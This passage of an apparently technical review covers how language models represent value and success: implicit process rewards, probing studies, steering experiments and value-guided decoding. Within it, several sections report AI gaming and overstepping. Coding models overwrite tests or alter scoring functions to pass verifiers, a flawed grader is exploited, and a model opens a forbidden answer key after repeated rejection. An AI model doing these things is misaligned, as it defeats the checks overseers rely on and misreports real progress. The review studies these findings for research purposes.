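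The models that scored steps best became poor at solving problems. The original Llama model solved 45.2% of the MATH500 problems, but only 25.8% after training with the DPO objective. A policy optimal for correctness would have solved more problems than the reference model, so optimality can't explain the good step scores. A model's log-ratios can evidently contain useful information about success even when the model is bad at solving problems.

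### Training with implicit rewards

*Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses such scores during reinforcement learning. Its method, PRIME, keeps the scorer separate from the policy, though both start as copies of the same model. After each batch of rollouts, a program checks the answers, the scorer learns from the results, and the policy learns from a combination of the outcome reward and the scorer's token-by-token rewards.

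After 240 training steps on mathematics and code, a 7-billion-parameter model averaged 41.0% over seven benchmarks with PRIME and 36.9% with outcome rewards alone. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% of the steps that outcome rewards alone required. When Cui and colleagues froze the scorer, it became less accurate as the policy changed, so they had to keep training it.

Cui and colleagues also tested the scores as a value function. In one run, they subtracted the summed log-ratios from the outcome reward as a baseline, and in another they added the log-ratios as rewards. The average benchmark result was 36.6% with the baseline, 37.8% with the added rewards, and 36.0% with neither. They conclude that implicit process reward models work better as reward models than as value models. One possible explanation is that the summed log-ratio starts at zero on every prompt, even though success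 is more likely on easy prompts than on hard ones. This can't be the only explanation, because an ordinary value network can start at a different value for each prompt and did no better (35.8%).

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) extends the approach to agents. It trains the scorer on pairs of attempts at the same task, so the starting value cancels, as it does in DPO.

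### Reading advantages from released models

PRIME and its successors train a dedicated scorer. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a released model and its base version already provide one. The scores, called the "progress advantage", are log-ratios between model pairs such as Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base.

Oh and colleagues used these scores to choose one of eight attempts at each task on four agent benchmarks. Average success rose from 54.7% to 62.1% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 33.1% to 38.8% for Gemma4-4B. Perfect selection would have reached 67.5% and 45.4%. Differences in task difficulty can't explain these gains, because the choice is among attempts at the same task. They picked the best way of combining token scores for each task, which inflates the gains, but they report that a single fixed rule also beat the alternatives.

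The scores also predicted whether single attempts at customer service tasks had succeeded, with AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.87 on 50 airline tasks and 0.66 to 0.72 on 114 retail tasks. On the retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which judged the attempts by reading them, achieved AUROCs of 0.85 to 0.90 for three of the four models.

A base model only approximates the true reference model, because developers usually do other training before reinforcement learning and seldom release the intermediate versions. To measure how much this matters, Oh and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on two puzzle games, so they knew the exact reference model. In Sokoban, a box-pushing game, they sampled 128 attempts at each of 64 puzzles. Selecting attempts by log-ratio found a successful one every time with the true reference model, but beat random choice by only 4.1 percentage points with the base model. In FrozenLake,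 where moves sometimes fail at random, selection fell far short of perfect even with the true reference model.

The Sokoban result is the clearest sign that reinforcement learning can leave usable information about success in the log-ratios. But it concerns finished attempts, and a forecast would have to rank unfinished ones. For finished attempts, the theory predicts that the log-ratios sum to (r − V*(s_0)) / b, which clearly separates successes from failures.

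Randomness in tool results also weakens the theory for agents. A lucky search result improves the agent's chance of success, but the log-ratios give only the advantage of the model's own tokens. Their sum therefore no longer equals the change in value since the start.

### How far real policies are from the optimum

Oh and colleagues assume that released models are close to optimal for their training objective. They concede that this assumption is "barely falsifiable" because developers rarely publish training details. A calculation suggests that the assumption is often badly wrong.

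*Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* states that a policy π̂ falls short of the best possible objective by b × KL(π̂ ‖ π*). This shortfall is also the average error, over the policy's own answers, from treating b times its total log-ratio as r − V*(s_0).

Suppose b = 0.05 and the reference model solves a problem 10% of the time. V* at the prompt is then 0.885. If reinforcement learning raises the success rate to 60%, the policy's objective is at most 0.60, since the penalty can only lower it, so the average error is at least 0.285. V* differs by only 0.11 between a state with a 90% chance of success and one with a 10% chance. The error comes from the wrong answers, which the optimal policy would almost never write. With b = 0.05, the optimal policy would multiply the odds of success by e^20, or about 485 million, which is far more than any real training run achieves.

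The log-ratios of an imperfect policy may still rank answers well, as in the Sokoban test, but the theory no longer guarantees it. Zhang describes a related problem that arises when a round of training improves each token choice according to the current policy's own advantages. The resulting policy generally differs from the optimal policy for whole answers. The log-ratio for that round includes a correction that varies from state to state, and the intermediate terms don't cancel when they are added up.

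Many training runs have no penalty. Cui and colleagues set the penalty to zero in every experiment, so the derivation applies at most to their scorer and not to the policy it trained. As b shrinks towards zero, the optimal policy approaches the reference model restricted to its successful answers. In the example with success rates of 80% and 20%, it would pick A with probability 0.8. But when b is exactly zero, every policy that always succeeds is equally good, including one that always picks A and one that always picks B, provided each then writes only successful continuations. The reward therefore no longer determines the log-ratios, and they depend on the details of the training run.

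Oh and colleagues argue that clipping, a rule in PPO and GRPO that discourages large changes in a token's probability, can replace the penalty. They prove that if every probability stays within a factor of 1 ± ε of the reference model's, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2. But clipping limits the change from the policy that generated the latest batch, not from the reference model. That policy changes throughout training, so hundreds of small changes can add up to a large one. Even a policy that stays close to the reference model may not have log-ratios that match the advantages.

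### Why log-ratios depend on wording

Even with suitable training data, log-ratios are a fragile way to store a judgement of quality. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) compared them with explicit reward models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the entries of the hidden state at the end of the answer. They trained both kinds from the same language models, on the same pairs of better and worse answers, with the same loss.

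In a simple test, the models learned to prefer four responses that expressed agreement with a statement to four that expressed disagreement. Both the explicit and implicit models ranked the original responses perfectly. When Razin and colleagues paraphrased the responses, the explicit models still ranked them perfectly, but the implicit models ranked only about 2% of the pairs correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

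The reason lies in how each kind learns. A training step on a better answer y⁺ and a worse answer y⁻ changes an explicit model's score for a new answer in proportion to

h_new · (h⁺ − h⁻),

if the hidden states h stay fixed. An answer with a similar meaning tends to have a similar hidden state, so its score rises too. In an implicit model, the change also depends on whether the answers share the same tokens. The probabilities of all tokens at a given position must sum to 1, so making "certainly" more likely can make "absolutely" less likely, even though the two words mean the same thing there. For one-token answers and fixed hidden states, Razin and colleagues prove that training never teaches an implicit model to rank two tokens that were absent from the training data.

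The results on real data were more mixed. The table gives the share of pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 0.752 | 0.646 |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 0.665 | 0.602 |
| General chat | Mathematics and code | 0.621 | 0.720 |
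| Mathematics | Similar mathematics | 0.971 | 0.972 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in a different style | 0.988 | 0.515 |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 0.505 | 0.517 |

Implicit models did worse when the wording changed but the subject stayed the same. They did better when the subject changed from chat to mathematics and code, but Razin and colleagues do not explain why.

The researchers also rejected the popular explanation that implicit models struggle because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The implicit models identified valid routes with 99.3% accuracy but could not produce any. The log-ratio measures how much more likely an answer is than under the reference model, so a correct answer can get a high score while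 remaining extremely unlikely.

All of these models learned from fixed pairs of answers, whereas a policy trained by RLVR learns from its own rollouts. None of this work tested whether the log-ratios of such a policy depend as heavily on wording.

### Outputs and hidden states

Even an optimal policy need not have a value estimate in its hidden states. The advantage of a token depends on the outputs of both the trained model and the reference model, and the trained model computes only its own. Its final hidden state determines π*(a | s) but may not contain the information needed to reconstruct π_ref(a | s). To recover the change in value since the prompt, the model would also have to sum the log-ratios of all its earlier tokens, and the objective does not require this.

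In the example with tokens A and B, the trained model only has to make A's logit 0.57 larger than B's on both prompts. It could have learned this difference directly, without computing the values 0.865 and 0.295 on the first prompt or 0.570 and 0 on the second. Estimating how promising each continuation is may well be useful to a model that generalises to new problems, but this is a hypothesis about how networks learn and doesn't follow from the equations.

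The derivation suggests a more specific test than searching for any signal that predicts success. If a model stored the quantity that its policy implies, a probe for changes in that quantity should match the log-ratios token by token, even where they disagree with the measured chance of success. If the probe followed the measured chance of success instead, it would have found an estimate that does not follow from the derivation.

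## Does reinforcement learning create the estimates, and do they follow reward or correctness?

Training on outcome rewards does not mathematically require a model to store an estimate of its chance of success, so only experiments can show whether training adds one. In the most relevant comparison of models before and after training, reinforcement learning seems to have linked a new task to a direction the model already had.

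### A maze with neutral symbols

Most training tasks reward behaviour that human text already treats as good or bad, such as getting a sum right or writing unsafe code. To study reward without such associations, Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026), in *How's it going?*, built a grid maze in which each square held one of three emoji. Moving onto a triangular ruler gave a positive reward, a card index gave a negative one, and a receipt gave a very small penalty. The researchers call these squares Gold, Mold and Path, but the models never saw those names.

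Williams (2026) describes the procedure in *Do bots feel bad?*, a philosophical review of this and related work. At each turn, the model read its coordinates and the symbols to its north, east, south and west, and replied with one letter. Squares turned to Mold once the model had visited them. The main model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct.

After training, the researchers recorded hidden states at the final move of many trajectories and computed

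v_Gold = mean h (ending on Gold) − mean h (ending elsewhere),

with a matching vector v_Mold. They also computed both vectors for the same model before it had trained on the maze.

In the trained models, v_Gold and v_Mold point in nearly opposite directions. This would be true by definition if trajectories ended only on Gold or Mold, so the result depends on the trajectories that ended on Path. Even with these included, the method biases the vectors towards opposite directions. If the three averages formed an equilateral triangle and had equal weight, the two vectors would have a cosine of −0.5. Subtracting only the Path average would give +0.5 for the same triangle. When the researchers did this, the vectors were still nearly opposite.

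The most important control was to swap the rewarded and punished emoji and train again. The effects were the same, so they come from the reward and not from a hidden association with rulers or card indexes.

The researchers then added the vectors to the models' hidden states on tasks unrelated to the maze. Adding v_Mold had four main effects:

- Answers to questions about the model's own state and about the emoji became more negative.
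- On GSM8K, the model fell into loops of self-doubt, repeatedly announcing mistakes and starting again.
- When asked whether its answer to a factual question was correct, the model gave "True" a lower probability.
- The model refused more requests, including harmless ones.

Adding v_Gold had the opposite effects. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov call the line between the two vectors a "functional welfare axis", meaning an estimate of how well or badly things are going relative to the system's goals. They do not claim that the model experiences anything.

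### Why they conclude that training recruited the axis

The vectors from the trained model had the same effects on the model that had never seen the maze and on models that had only been pretrained. The later layers of a pretrained model evidently already respond to this direction. The test on pretrained models matters because Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through other training after pretraining, which might have created the direction.

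Before maze training, the vectors for Gold and Mold endings had little relation to emotion concepts. Afterwards, v_Gold lay on the side of pleasant emotions and v_Mold on the side of unpleasant ones. Williams reports a cosine of 0.12 between the axis and the main pleasant–unpleasant direction. Two random directions in this model's 2,560-dimensional hidden states would typically have a cosine of about 0.02 in magnitude, so the alignment is unlikely to be chance, but most of the axis lies outside the pleasant–unpleasant direction.

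The conference version, *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis*, adds that the effects largely persist when supervised fine-tuning replaces reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples, without reward or punishment, so the axis may mark whether a move fits what the model has learned to do under either kind of training.

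Work by Abdullah and colleagues, cited in *Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues, 2026), also suggests that the axis existed before reinforcement learning. They found that part of the axis already lay among the directions that the model can express in words, and that reinforcement learning enlarged that part.

All this is good evidence that reward training can work through an existing direction, but weaker evidence about RLVR on mathematics, which can involve far longer training on much harder problems. A small model that learns a maze quickly has little need to develop anything new.

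### What the axis measures

Han, Chalmers and Izmailov also report that the axis tracks correctness on mathematics and on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Hidden states lay closer to Gold and further from Mold for correct answers than for incorrect ones, even among answers given with similar confidence. This was also true of the model that had not been trained on the maze.

Williams points out, however, that on GSM8K the researchers told the model "That's right" or "That's wrong" and read the hidden state immediately afterwards, when the text already contained the result. A value function would be high after positive feedback and low after negative feedback, but so would a representation of praise and criticism. Comparing answers with similar confidence doesn't solve this problem, because the feedback reveals the result at every level of confidence. Telling the model that some of its right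 answers were wrong would show whether the axis follows correctness or the feedback.

The maze vectors have a similar limitation. The prompt includes the neighbouring squares, so the symbol to the north is already in the model's input when it writes "N". The vectors therefore describe an immediate outcome that is already certain, rather than forecasting an uncertain one, such as whether a half-finished proof will succeed.

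Readers of the paper have also asked whether the vectors track the total reward of a trajectory or only the square at its end, which the researchers had not tested. Others asked whether trained models see themselves as seeking Gold. The researchers asked the models about the emoji, but the models' answers without steering gave no clear sign that they had come to like Gold outside the maze.

Jhaveri and colleagues object that a state defined only by progress towards a goal predicts too little, because a model that registers failure might cheat, give up or try harder. They also note that the strongest effects come from steering, and that naturally occurring states are weaker. In their tests on Gemma 3 27B, rejecting the model's answers seven times raised its rate of misbehaviour, such as opening a forbidden answer key, from 49% to 65%. Readings from probes for frustration and desperation also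 rose, and higher readings predicted more misbehaviour. Steering along the desperation direction did not increase misbehaviour, but the steering was mild.

### A direction can exist before the model acts on it

Training could change how a model uses a direction without changing the direction itself. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, found a case of this with valence, the difference between good and bad states. They built a steering vector from short first-person passages about states such as contentment and distress. They had a model write about visits to two "zones" with meaningless names, six times each.

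The model wrote all these passages without steering. Berg and Kaiser then fed the text back in and steered the model only while it processed the passages about one zone. They switched the steering off and asked the model which zone it would like to continue in. The text was the same in every condition, and only the KV cache, the model's stored computations for the earlier text, differed.

In five of seven models, positive steering made the model more likely to choose the steered zone and negative steering made it less likely. Berg and Kaiser repeated the test on successive versions of OLMo-2-32B, an open model whose developers released intermediate training checkpoints. The base model's choices hardly depended on the hidden steering. The effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning and emerged mainly during DPO. However, Jhaveri and colleagues report that the valence directions hardly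 changed between these stages.

Preference training therefore seems to have connected an existing direction to the model's choices. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that DPO changed which words scored highest on their value axis. But DPO doesn't train on outcome rewards, and valence isn't the chance of solving a problem. The effect on choice was also about the same size when the passages described another person's visit, which suggests the model stored the valence as a fact about the zone rather than as a record of how its own attempt had gone.

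### Difficulty probes during GRPO

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, tracked probes over a GRPO training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 8,890 of the harder problems in MATH and saved the model after every step. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2% at step 43 of 67.

At each step, they fitted new linear probes to predict two kinds of difficulty. Human difficulty was based on students' results on AMC problems, and model difficulty on language models' results on GSM8K questions. The human-difficulty probes stayed level or improved, especially in the middle layers. The model-difficulty probes got worse in most early and middle layers, by up to 50%.

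Lugoloobi and Russell then tested whether checkpoints with better probes were also more accurate. Probe quality and accuracy might both improve just from longer training, so they first removed the linear trend over training steps from each. After this adjustment, better human-difficulty probes were associated with higher accuracy (slope +6.66, p < 0.001), while better model-difficulty probes were associated with lower accuracy (slope −0.63, p = 0.022).

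These p-values are probably too small. The checkpoints all come from one run, and each differs from the last by a single update, so they are far from independent. Removing a linear trend also leaves any curved trend in the data. If accuracy and the probe's score both rose quickly and then levelled off, they would still be correlated after the linear trend was removed, even if neither affected the other.

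The results are also weak evidence about a model's estimate of its own success, because neither target is the model's own success rate. The GSM8K labels describe how other models on a public leaderboard performed, and they stayed fixed while Qwen improved. A probe for an accurate self-estimate should get worse at predicting those labels as Qwen starts to fail on different problems from the other models. Measuring the self-estimate would require sampling many answers from each checkpoint and using its success rates as the target.

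The paper also reports results for 60 finished models. The table shows Spearman correlations for five base models and the R1-Distill models built on them. Codeforces is a set of programming problems with human difficulty ratings.

| Base model → distilled model | Human difficulty, AMC | Model difficulty, GSM8K | Human difficulty, Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.824 → 0.833 | 0.454 → 0.440 | 0.541 → 0.629 |
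| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.838 → 0.842 | 0.399 → 0.473 | 0.564 → 0.658 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.860 → 0.871 | 0.489 → 0.487 | 0.624 → 0.718 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.841 → 0.851 | 0.530 → 0.531 | 0.630 → 0.705 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.855 → 0.846 | 0.499 → 0.526 | 0.592 → 0.718 |

Probes decode human difficulty in mathematics almost as well before reasoning training as after it. The gain on programming is larger, but it doesn't require reasoning training, since the ordinary instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B scored even higher, at 0.757. Some of the gain may come from the prompt format, because the probes read the tokens that follow the question in a chat template, which a base model may never have learned to use.

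Lugoloobi and Russell also steered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along the difficulty direction. Steering it towards "easy" raised its accuracy on MATH500, shortened its answers and made it write more Python code. In their main example, the unsteered model repeated one word until it reached the length limit. Steering may therefore have helped by preventing such loops, without changing the model's estimate of difficulty. Lugoloobi and Russell suggest that GRPO and steering share a mechanism, because both increased the use of code.

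### Reasoning models and instruct models

The main evidence that reasoning training adds something new comes from Zhang and colleagues, who compared R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. A probe for correct answers ranked answers much less accurately and was much less well calibrated on the instruct model. They suggest that the R1-distilled model probably acquired its information about correctness during training on long reasoning.

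But the comparison can't show what reinforcement learning does to a model. The instruct model and the reasoning model are separate descendants of the same base model, and the reasoning model learned by imitation rather than from outcome rewards.

The two probes also used different inputs. The reasoning model's probe read the end of a stretch of reasoning that contained an intermediate answer, while the instruct model's probe read the end of a complete short solution. Zhang and colleagues partly addressed this by also testing the reasoning model's probe on final answers alone, but the text before those answers still differed between the models. A reasoning model often checks its work in writing, and a probe can detect the result of that check. The reasoning model also provided several labelled answers per problem for training, while the instruct model provided one.

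An experimenter could separate the model's effect from the text's by feeding the same solutions to both models and probing each at the same tokens. If probes still did better on the reasoning model, that model would be adding information that the text alone doesn't provide. Repeating this with the base model and a version of it trained only on outcome rewards would test the effect of reinforcement learning.

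The closest existing comparisons show little sign that reinforcement learning creates a new estimate. Kirin's within-problem test gave similarly weak results before and after further reinforcement learning, and Xu and colleagues found considerable overlap between the "value neurons" of a model and those of its RLVR-trained versions. Demircan and colleagues found signals resembling temporal-difference (TD) errors in models, and their finding did not rely on reward training. Reinforcement learning may still sharpen an estimate on the problems used in training, which none of these results rules out.

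### Correctness, confidence and expected reward

Even if a probe could clearly decode more after reinforcement learning, this would not show whether the model had come to represent correctness, confidence or expected reward more clearly. Correctness is whether the answer is right, confidence is the probability the model assigns to its being right, and expected reward is the probability that the grader will accept it. On a mathematics problem with a reliable answer checker, a good estimate of any one of these is also a good estimate of the other two.

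Researchers often switch between reward and correctness without saying so. For example, *Right Makes Might* (2026) cites a linear probe that predicts reward nearly as well as a full reward model, and takes this as confirmation that hidden states encode correctness.

Random mistakes by the grader would not separate the quantities. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a share a of incorrect answers and wrongly rejects a share b of correct ones. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, its expected reward is

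p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p.

With a = 0.10 and b = 0.05, answers with a 20% and an 80% chance of being correct have expected rewards of 0.27 and 0.78. A perfect predictor of correctness and a perfect predictor of reward would therefore rank all answers in the same order.

The probability of reward and the probability of correctness differ when the model can tell which wrong answers the grader will accept. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes cases in which coding models overwrote tests or altered the scoring function, and reasoning models satisfied a checker without doing the intended reasoning. In the paper's own tasks, the model is asked to find a general rule that fits labelled examples, but a program that lists the positive examples could fit them all without containing such a rule.

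*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes a task that would suit a probing experiment. The prompt gives six digits, each a 1 or a 2, and a table for replacing each digit with a pair of digits. For example, if 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 11, then 1 2 1 2 2 1 becomes 21 11 21 11 11 21. The flawed grader checks only the last pair. A model that works out the last pair and guesses the other ten digits always earns the reward, but its full answer is correct only once in 1,024 attempts on average.

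To test whether a model estimates reward or correctness, researchers could train a probe only on answers for which the two labels agree, those that are correct and rewarded or wrong and unrewarded. They would then apply it to wrong answers that earn the reward. High scores would suggest that the probe follows reward, and low scores that it follows correctness. Training separate probes on reward and correctness labels would not settle the question, because the hidden states might contain information about both, and each probe would then find whichever it was trained on.

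Running the same test on the model before reinforcement learning, and on a copy trained with a full checker, would show whether the flawed reward had changed the signal. No probing study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made this comparison on a model trained with an exploitable grader. Steering experiments would still be needed to show that the model uses the signal.

The maze experiment can't show whether the representation follows reward or correctness. Its emoji-swap control shows that the representation follows whichever symbol the researchers reward, but the maze has no standard of correctness separate from reward. Researchers could distinguish the two by instructing the model to reach one symbol while rewarding it during training for reaching another.

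### Why a forecast of reward is not a goal

Even if such an experiment found an accurate estimate of expected reward, the model could still be indifferent to reward. During training, a program outside the model computes the reward, and the update changes the weights directly. As Williams points out about the maze, this process doesn't require the model to represent reward.

In the digit task, for example, a model's estimate of the reward might correctly reflect that the grader checks only the last pair, yet the model might still convert all six digits carefully. The estimate would not explain this choice, because a careless answer would receive the same reward. Another model might guess the first ten digits because training had reinforced this habit, without predicting what the grader would do.

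To show that reward is the goal, researchers would have to change the reward that the model expects and see whether its choices change to match. For example, they could tell a model trained on the flawed grader that the grader now checks only the first pair. A model that pursues reward should switch its effort to the first pair without further training, while one that had only learned a habit should continue to work out the last pair. But a model might also switch because it treats the statement about the grader as an instruction, so the test would also need cases in which the user explicitly asks for a fully correct answer.

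Some evidence suggests that internal values can drive a model's choices, but it concerns preferences between tasks. Williams describes work by Gilg and colleagues, who found a direction in Gemma-3-27B that tracked how much the model preferred each task. Steering along this direction could make the model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected. But removing the direction barely changed the model's ordinary choices, and steering had no such effect on the larger Qwen-3.5-122B.

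Berg and Kaiser tested a behavior closer to seeking a reward signal directly. They gave OLMo-2-32B tools to switch steering of its own hidden states on or off, but didn't tell it what the steering did. The model did not tend to switch on positive steering, but it regularly removed negative steering, and did so more often at higher doses. It also removed negative steering more often than steering in random directions. Avoiding an imposed disturbance is a kind of preference over internal states, but it doesn't show that the model pursues the reward it received in training.

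## How do value functions guide decoding and tree search?

Developers can use value estimates without determining what a model's hidden states contain. They can train a separate network, or an extra output on an existing one, to score partial texts, and use the scores to guide decoding. This value function is explicit, unlike one inferred from token probabilities. The amount it improves the model's output is also evidence about the policy, because it could improve little if the policy's own token choices already made full use of the same information.

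### Changing the odds of the next token

The most direct method raises the probability of tokens with high estimated values. An early example is implicit language Q-learning (ILQL), which Snell, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Offline RL for Natural Language Generation with Implicit Language Q Learning*. It samples each token from

π(a | s) ∝ π_data(a | s) × e^(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))),

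where π_data is a language model that imitates a collection of texts, Q and V are learned estimates, and β sets the strength of the guidance. V(s) is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect the choice. Suppose token A has a probability of 0.8 and a Q of 0.4, and token B has a probability of 0.2 and a Q of 0.8. With β = 4, the odds of B rise by a factor of e^1.6, or about 5, and its probability rises from 20% to 55%.

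ILQL uses a form of Q-learning to learn its values from a fixed set of texts with rewards. It fits V to Q with an asymmetric squared error. When the asymmetry parameter is 0.9, for example, the error penalizes a V below Q nine times as heavily as a V equally far above it. V is therefore close to the Q of the best tokens in the data. It estimates the reward achievable by combining the best choices in the data, rather than the expected reward if the model continues as usual.

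Snell and colleagues illustrate the difference with film reviews. In their example, reviews that start "The movie wasn't" are usually negative, but the most positive reviews also start that way. A value function based on averages would steer away from that opening, while ILQL can learn that it leads to the best reviews.

The ILQL experiments used GPT-2 small and are now mainly of historical interest. In one, the model asked questions to identify an image. It lost one point for each turn without success and two points for each "yes" or "no" answer. ILQL averaged −5.57, compared with −5.91 for a value function based on averages and −7.48 for fine-tuning on the best dialogues. Without the yes/no penalty, the human dialogues were already close to optimal, and all three methods scored within 0.2 points of each other.

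Reweighting can fail badly on tokens that rarely appear in the data, because their Q estimates may be far off and the formula exponentiates the error. In the example above, a nonsense token with a probability of 0.001 and a mistaken Q of 2 would be chosen about 25% of the time. Snell and colleagues added a training term that lowers the Q of tokens absent from the data.

Small errors on ordinary tokens matter too. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* uses a toy model that writes random strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, where only strings without a *c* are acceptable. A random ten-letter string is acceptable with probability (2/3)^10, or 1.7%, so it takes about 58 complete strings to find an acceptable one. With an exact value function, the sampler can reject each *c* as soon as it appears and needs only about 15 letters in total. But if the estimated value is 10% too high whenever the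 last letter is an *a*, the sampler picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 1,000 letters this gives about 524 *a*'s, a count that an unbiased sampler would reach or exceed only about 7% of the time.

In the paper's second example, the value estimate is accurate but arrives one token late. Every candidate for the next token then gets the same score, so reweighting them has no effect, but the late score could still show that the previous token was a mistake. The paper therefore proposes a sampler that sometimes erases tokens, and proves that this prevents a broad class of value errors from building up as the text gets longer.

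### Scoring chunks of text

A value function can also compare longer pieces of text, which helps when a signal appears only after several tokens. In chunk-level beam search, the model generates K different continuations of L tokens for each of W partial answers. The search then keeps the W results with the highest values and extends those next.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, combined this with token reweighting. Their implicit scorer is the log-ratio between a small model trained with DPO and its untrained version. Their explicit scorer is a network trained to predict the final reward from every partial answer, by minimising

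½ Σ (V(x, y up to token t) − r(x, y))².

In the combined method, the implicit scorer reweights tokens and the explicit scorer selects chunks. The researchers guided Llama 2 chat models with scorers based on smaller open models, using W = 2, K = 2 and L = 30. The table gives the length-adjusted share of 805 instructions on which GPT-4 Turbo, as judge, preferred the guided answer to its own.

| Guidance | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
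|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 16.9% |
| Implicit scorer on tokens | 10.1% | 16.1% |
| Implicit scorer on chunks | 12.0% | 18.6% |
| Explicit scorer on complete answers | 12.0% | 18.7% |
| Explicit scorer on chunks | 13.8% | 19.3% |
| Implicit on tokens, explicit on chunks | 16.5% | 20.7% |

The paper concludes that implicit scorers work better on tokens and explicit ones on chunks. Its table supports the claim about chunks more clearly than the claim about tokens. By itself, the implicit scorer had almost no effect on tokens and a larger effect on chunks, though it did help when combined with the explicit scorer. Reweighting also takes a lot of compute because both small models must run at every token, and the paper suggests that chunk search alone may be more efficient. These results are also dated, and they concern a judge's preferences rather than correct answers.

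### Monte Carlo tree search, step by step

Beam search discards a partial answer for good once its score falls behind. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which Google DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, can return to an option it had neglected. Before committing to a token, it runs a number of simulations, each of which adds one state to a tree of possible continuations. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Don't throw away your value model!*, applied it to text in four stages:

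1. **Selection.** Starting from the current text, the search moves down the tree to a state it has not yet explored. At each state s it takes the token with the highest Q(s, a) + c × π(a | s) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s′)). N(s) counts visits to the current state, N(s′) counts visits to the state that the token leads to, and c sets how much to explore. This is the PUCT rule. Its second term favours tokens that the policy likes and shrinks as the search visits them.
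2. **Expansion.** The search adds the policy's most likely next tokens as new branches.
3. **Evaluation.** The value network scores the new state. There is no need to write the text to its end.
4. **Backup.** The search carries the score back up the path, updating the visit counts and average values of the earlier states.

After the last simulation, the model writes the token with the most visits, or samples a token in proportion to its visits.

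Suppose the policy gives token A a probability of 0.6 and token B 0.4, the current text has a value of 0.5, and c = 1. To keep the tree small, suppose also that each branch has only one plausible continuation, so a branch's Q is the value of its newest state. The search counts the initial evaluation of the current text as its first visit and starts both Q values at 0.5.

| Simulation | PUCT score of A | PUCT score of B | Branch followed | Value of new state | Q(A), Q(B) | Visits to A, B |
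|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 0.90 | A | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1, 0 |
| 2 | 1.02 | 1.07 | B | 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 | 1, 1 |
| 3 | 1.12 | 0.85 | A | 0.2 | 0.2, 0.5 | 2, 1 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.90 | B | 0.8 | 0.2, 0.8 | 2, 2 |
| 5 | 0.65 | 1.10 | B | 0.7 | 0.2, 0.7 | 2, 3 |
| 6 | 0.69 | 0.94 | B | 0.9 | 0.2, 0.9 | 2, 4 |

After two simulations, A has both the higher policy probability and the higher value estimate. The third simulation goes one token past A and reaches a continuation with a low estimated value. B ends with twice as many visits as A, so the model outputs B. Reweighting by the values of the first tokens alone would have made A even more likely.

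### Reusing the value network from PPO

Developers normally discard PPO's critic when training ends. Liu and colleagues kept it to guide Monte Carlo tree search, in a method they call PPO-MCTS. The critic suits this purpose because it was trained to score partial texts generated by the same policy.

Liu and colleagues had to modify standard Monte Carlo tree search to use PPO's value model. The search usually starts unexplored branches at a value of zero, but PPO's values can be in the tens. If the first token explored gets a Q of 20 and the alternatives start at zero, the search may never try them and just follow the policy's most probable token. They instead started each branch at the value of its parent state. Without this change, the best success rate on their main task was 7 points lower, and with the default exploration setting the texts became much more repetitive.

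The search also had to use the same rewards as the critic's training. PPO subtracts a penalty at each token for drifting from the reference model, so the search included this penalty in Q. This isn't possible with versions of PPO that rescale rewards by an amount that changes with every batch and is lost after training. For those, the researchers dropped the penalty, which makes it easier for the search to exploit flaws in the reward. When the reward model wasn't available, they scored finished texts with the critic, although PPO doesn't train the critic on finished texts.

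They tested four tasks, comparing the search with ordinary sampling from the same policy:

| Task | Measure | PPO alone | With search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue a negative text positively | Success rate | 52.4% | 86.7% |
| Continue a positive text negatively | Success rate | 65.3% | 91.1% |
| Avoid toxic continuations | Highest toxicity in 25 samples | 0.188 | 0.124 |
| State facts that help answer questions | Accuracy of the answers | 58.7% | 59.1% |
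| Be a helpful and harmless chatbot | Average reward | 1.72 | 1.75 |

The gains were large for sentiment and toxicity, where texts were at most 20 tokens long, and small for the other two tasks. Some of the sentiment gain came from sampling less randomly. With one simulation and one candidate token, the method always picks the policy's most likely token. This alone raised the share of positive continuations to 64.1%, but the continuations hardly varied.

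The value network and the look-ahead both contributed to the rest of the improvement. Replacing the value network with the reward model lowered the success rate from 86.7% to 81.0%. Using the value network to reweight single tokens, without a tree, gave 62.5%, though with fewer candidates per token. Choosing the best of 50 complete texts gave 72.2% when the reward model scored them, but 51.5% when the value network did. The latter was no better than ordinary sampling, perhaps because the value network had not been trained on finished texts.

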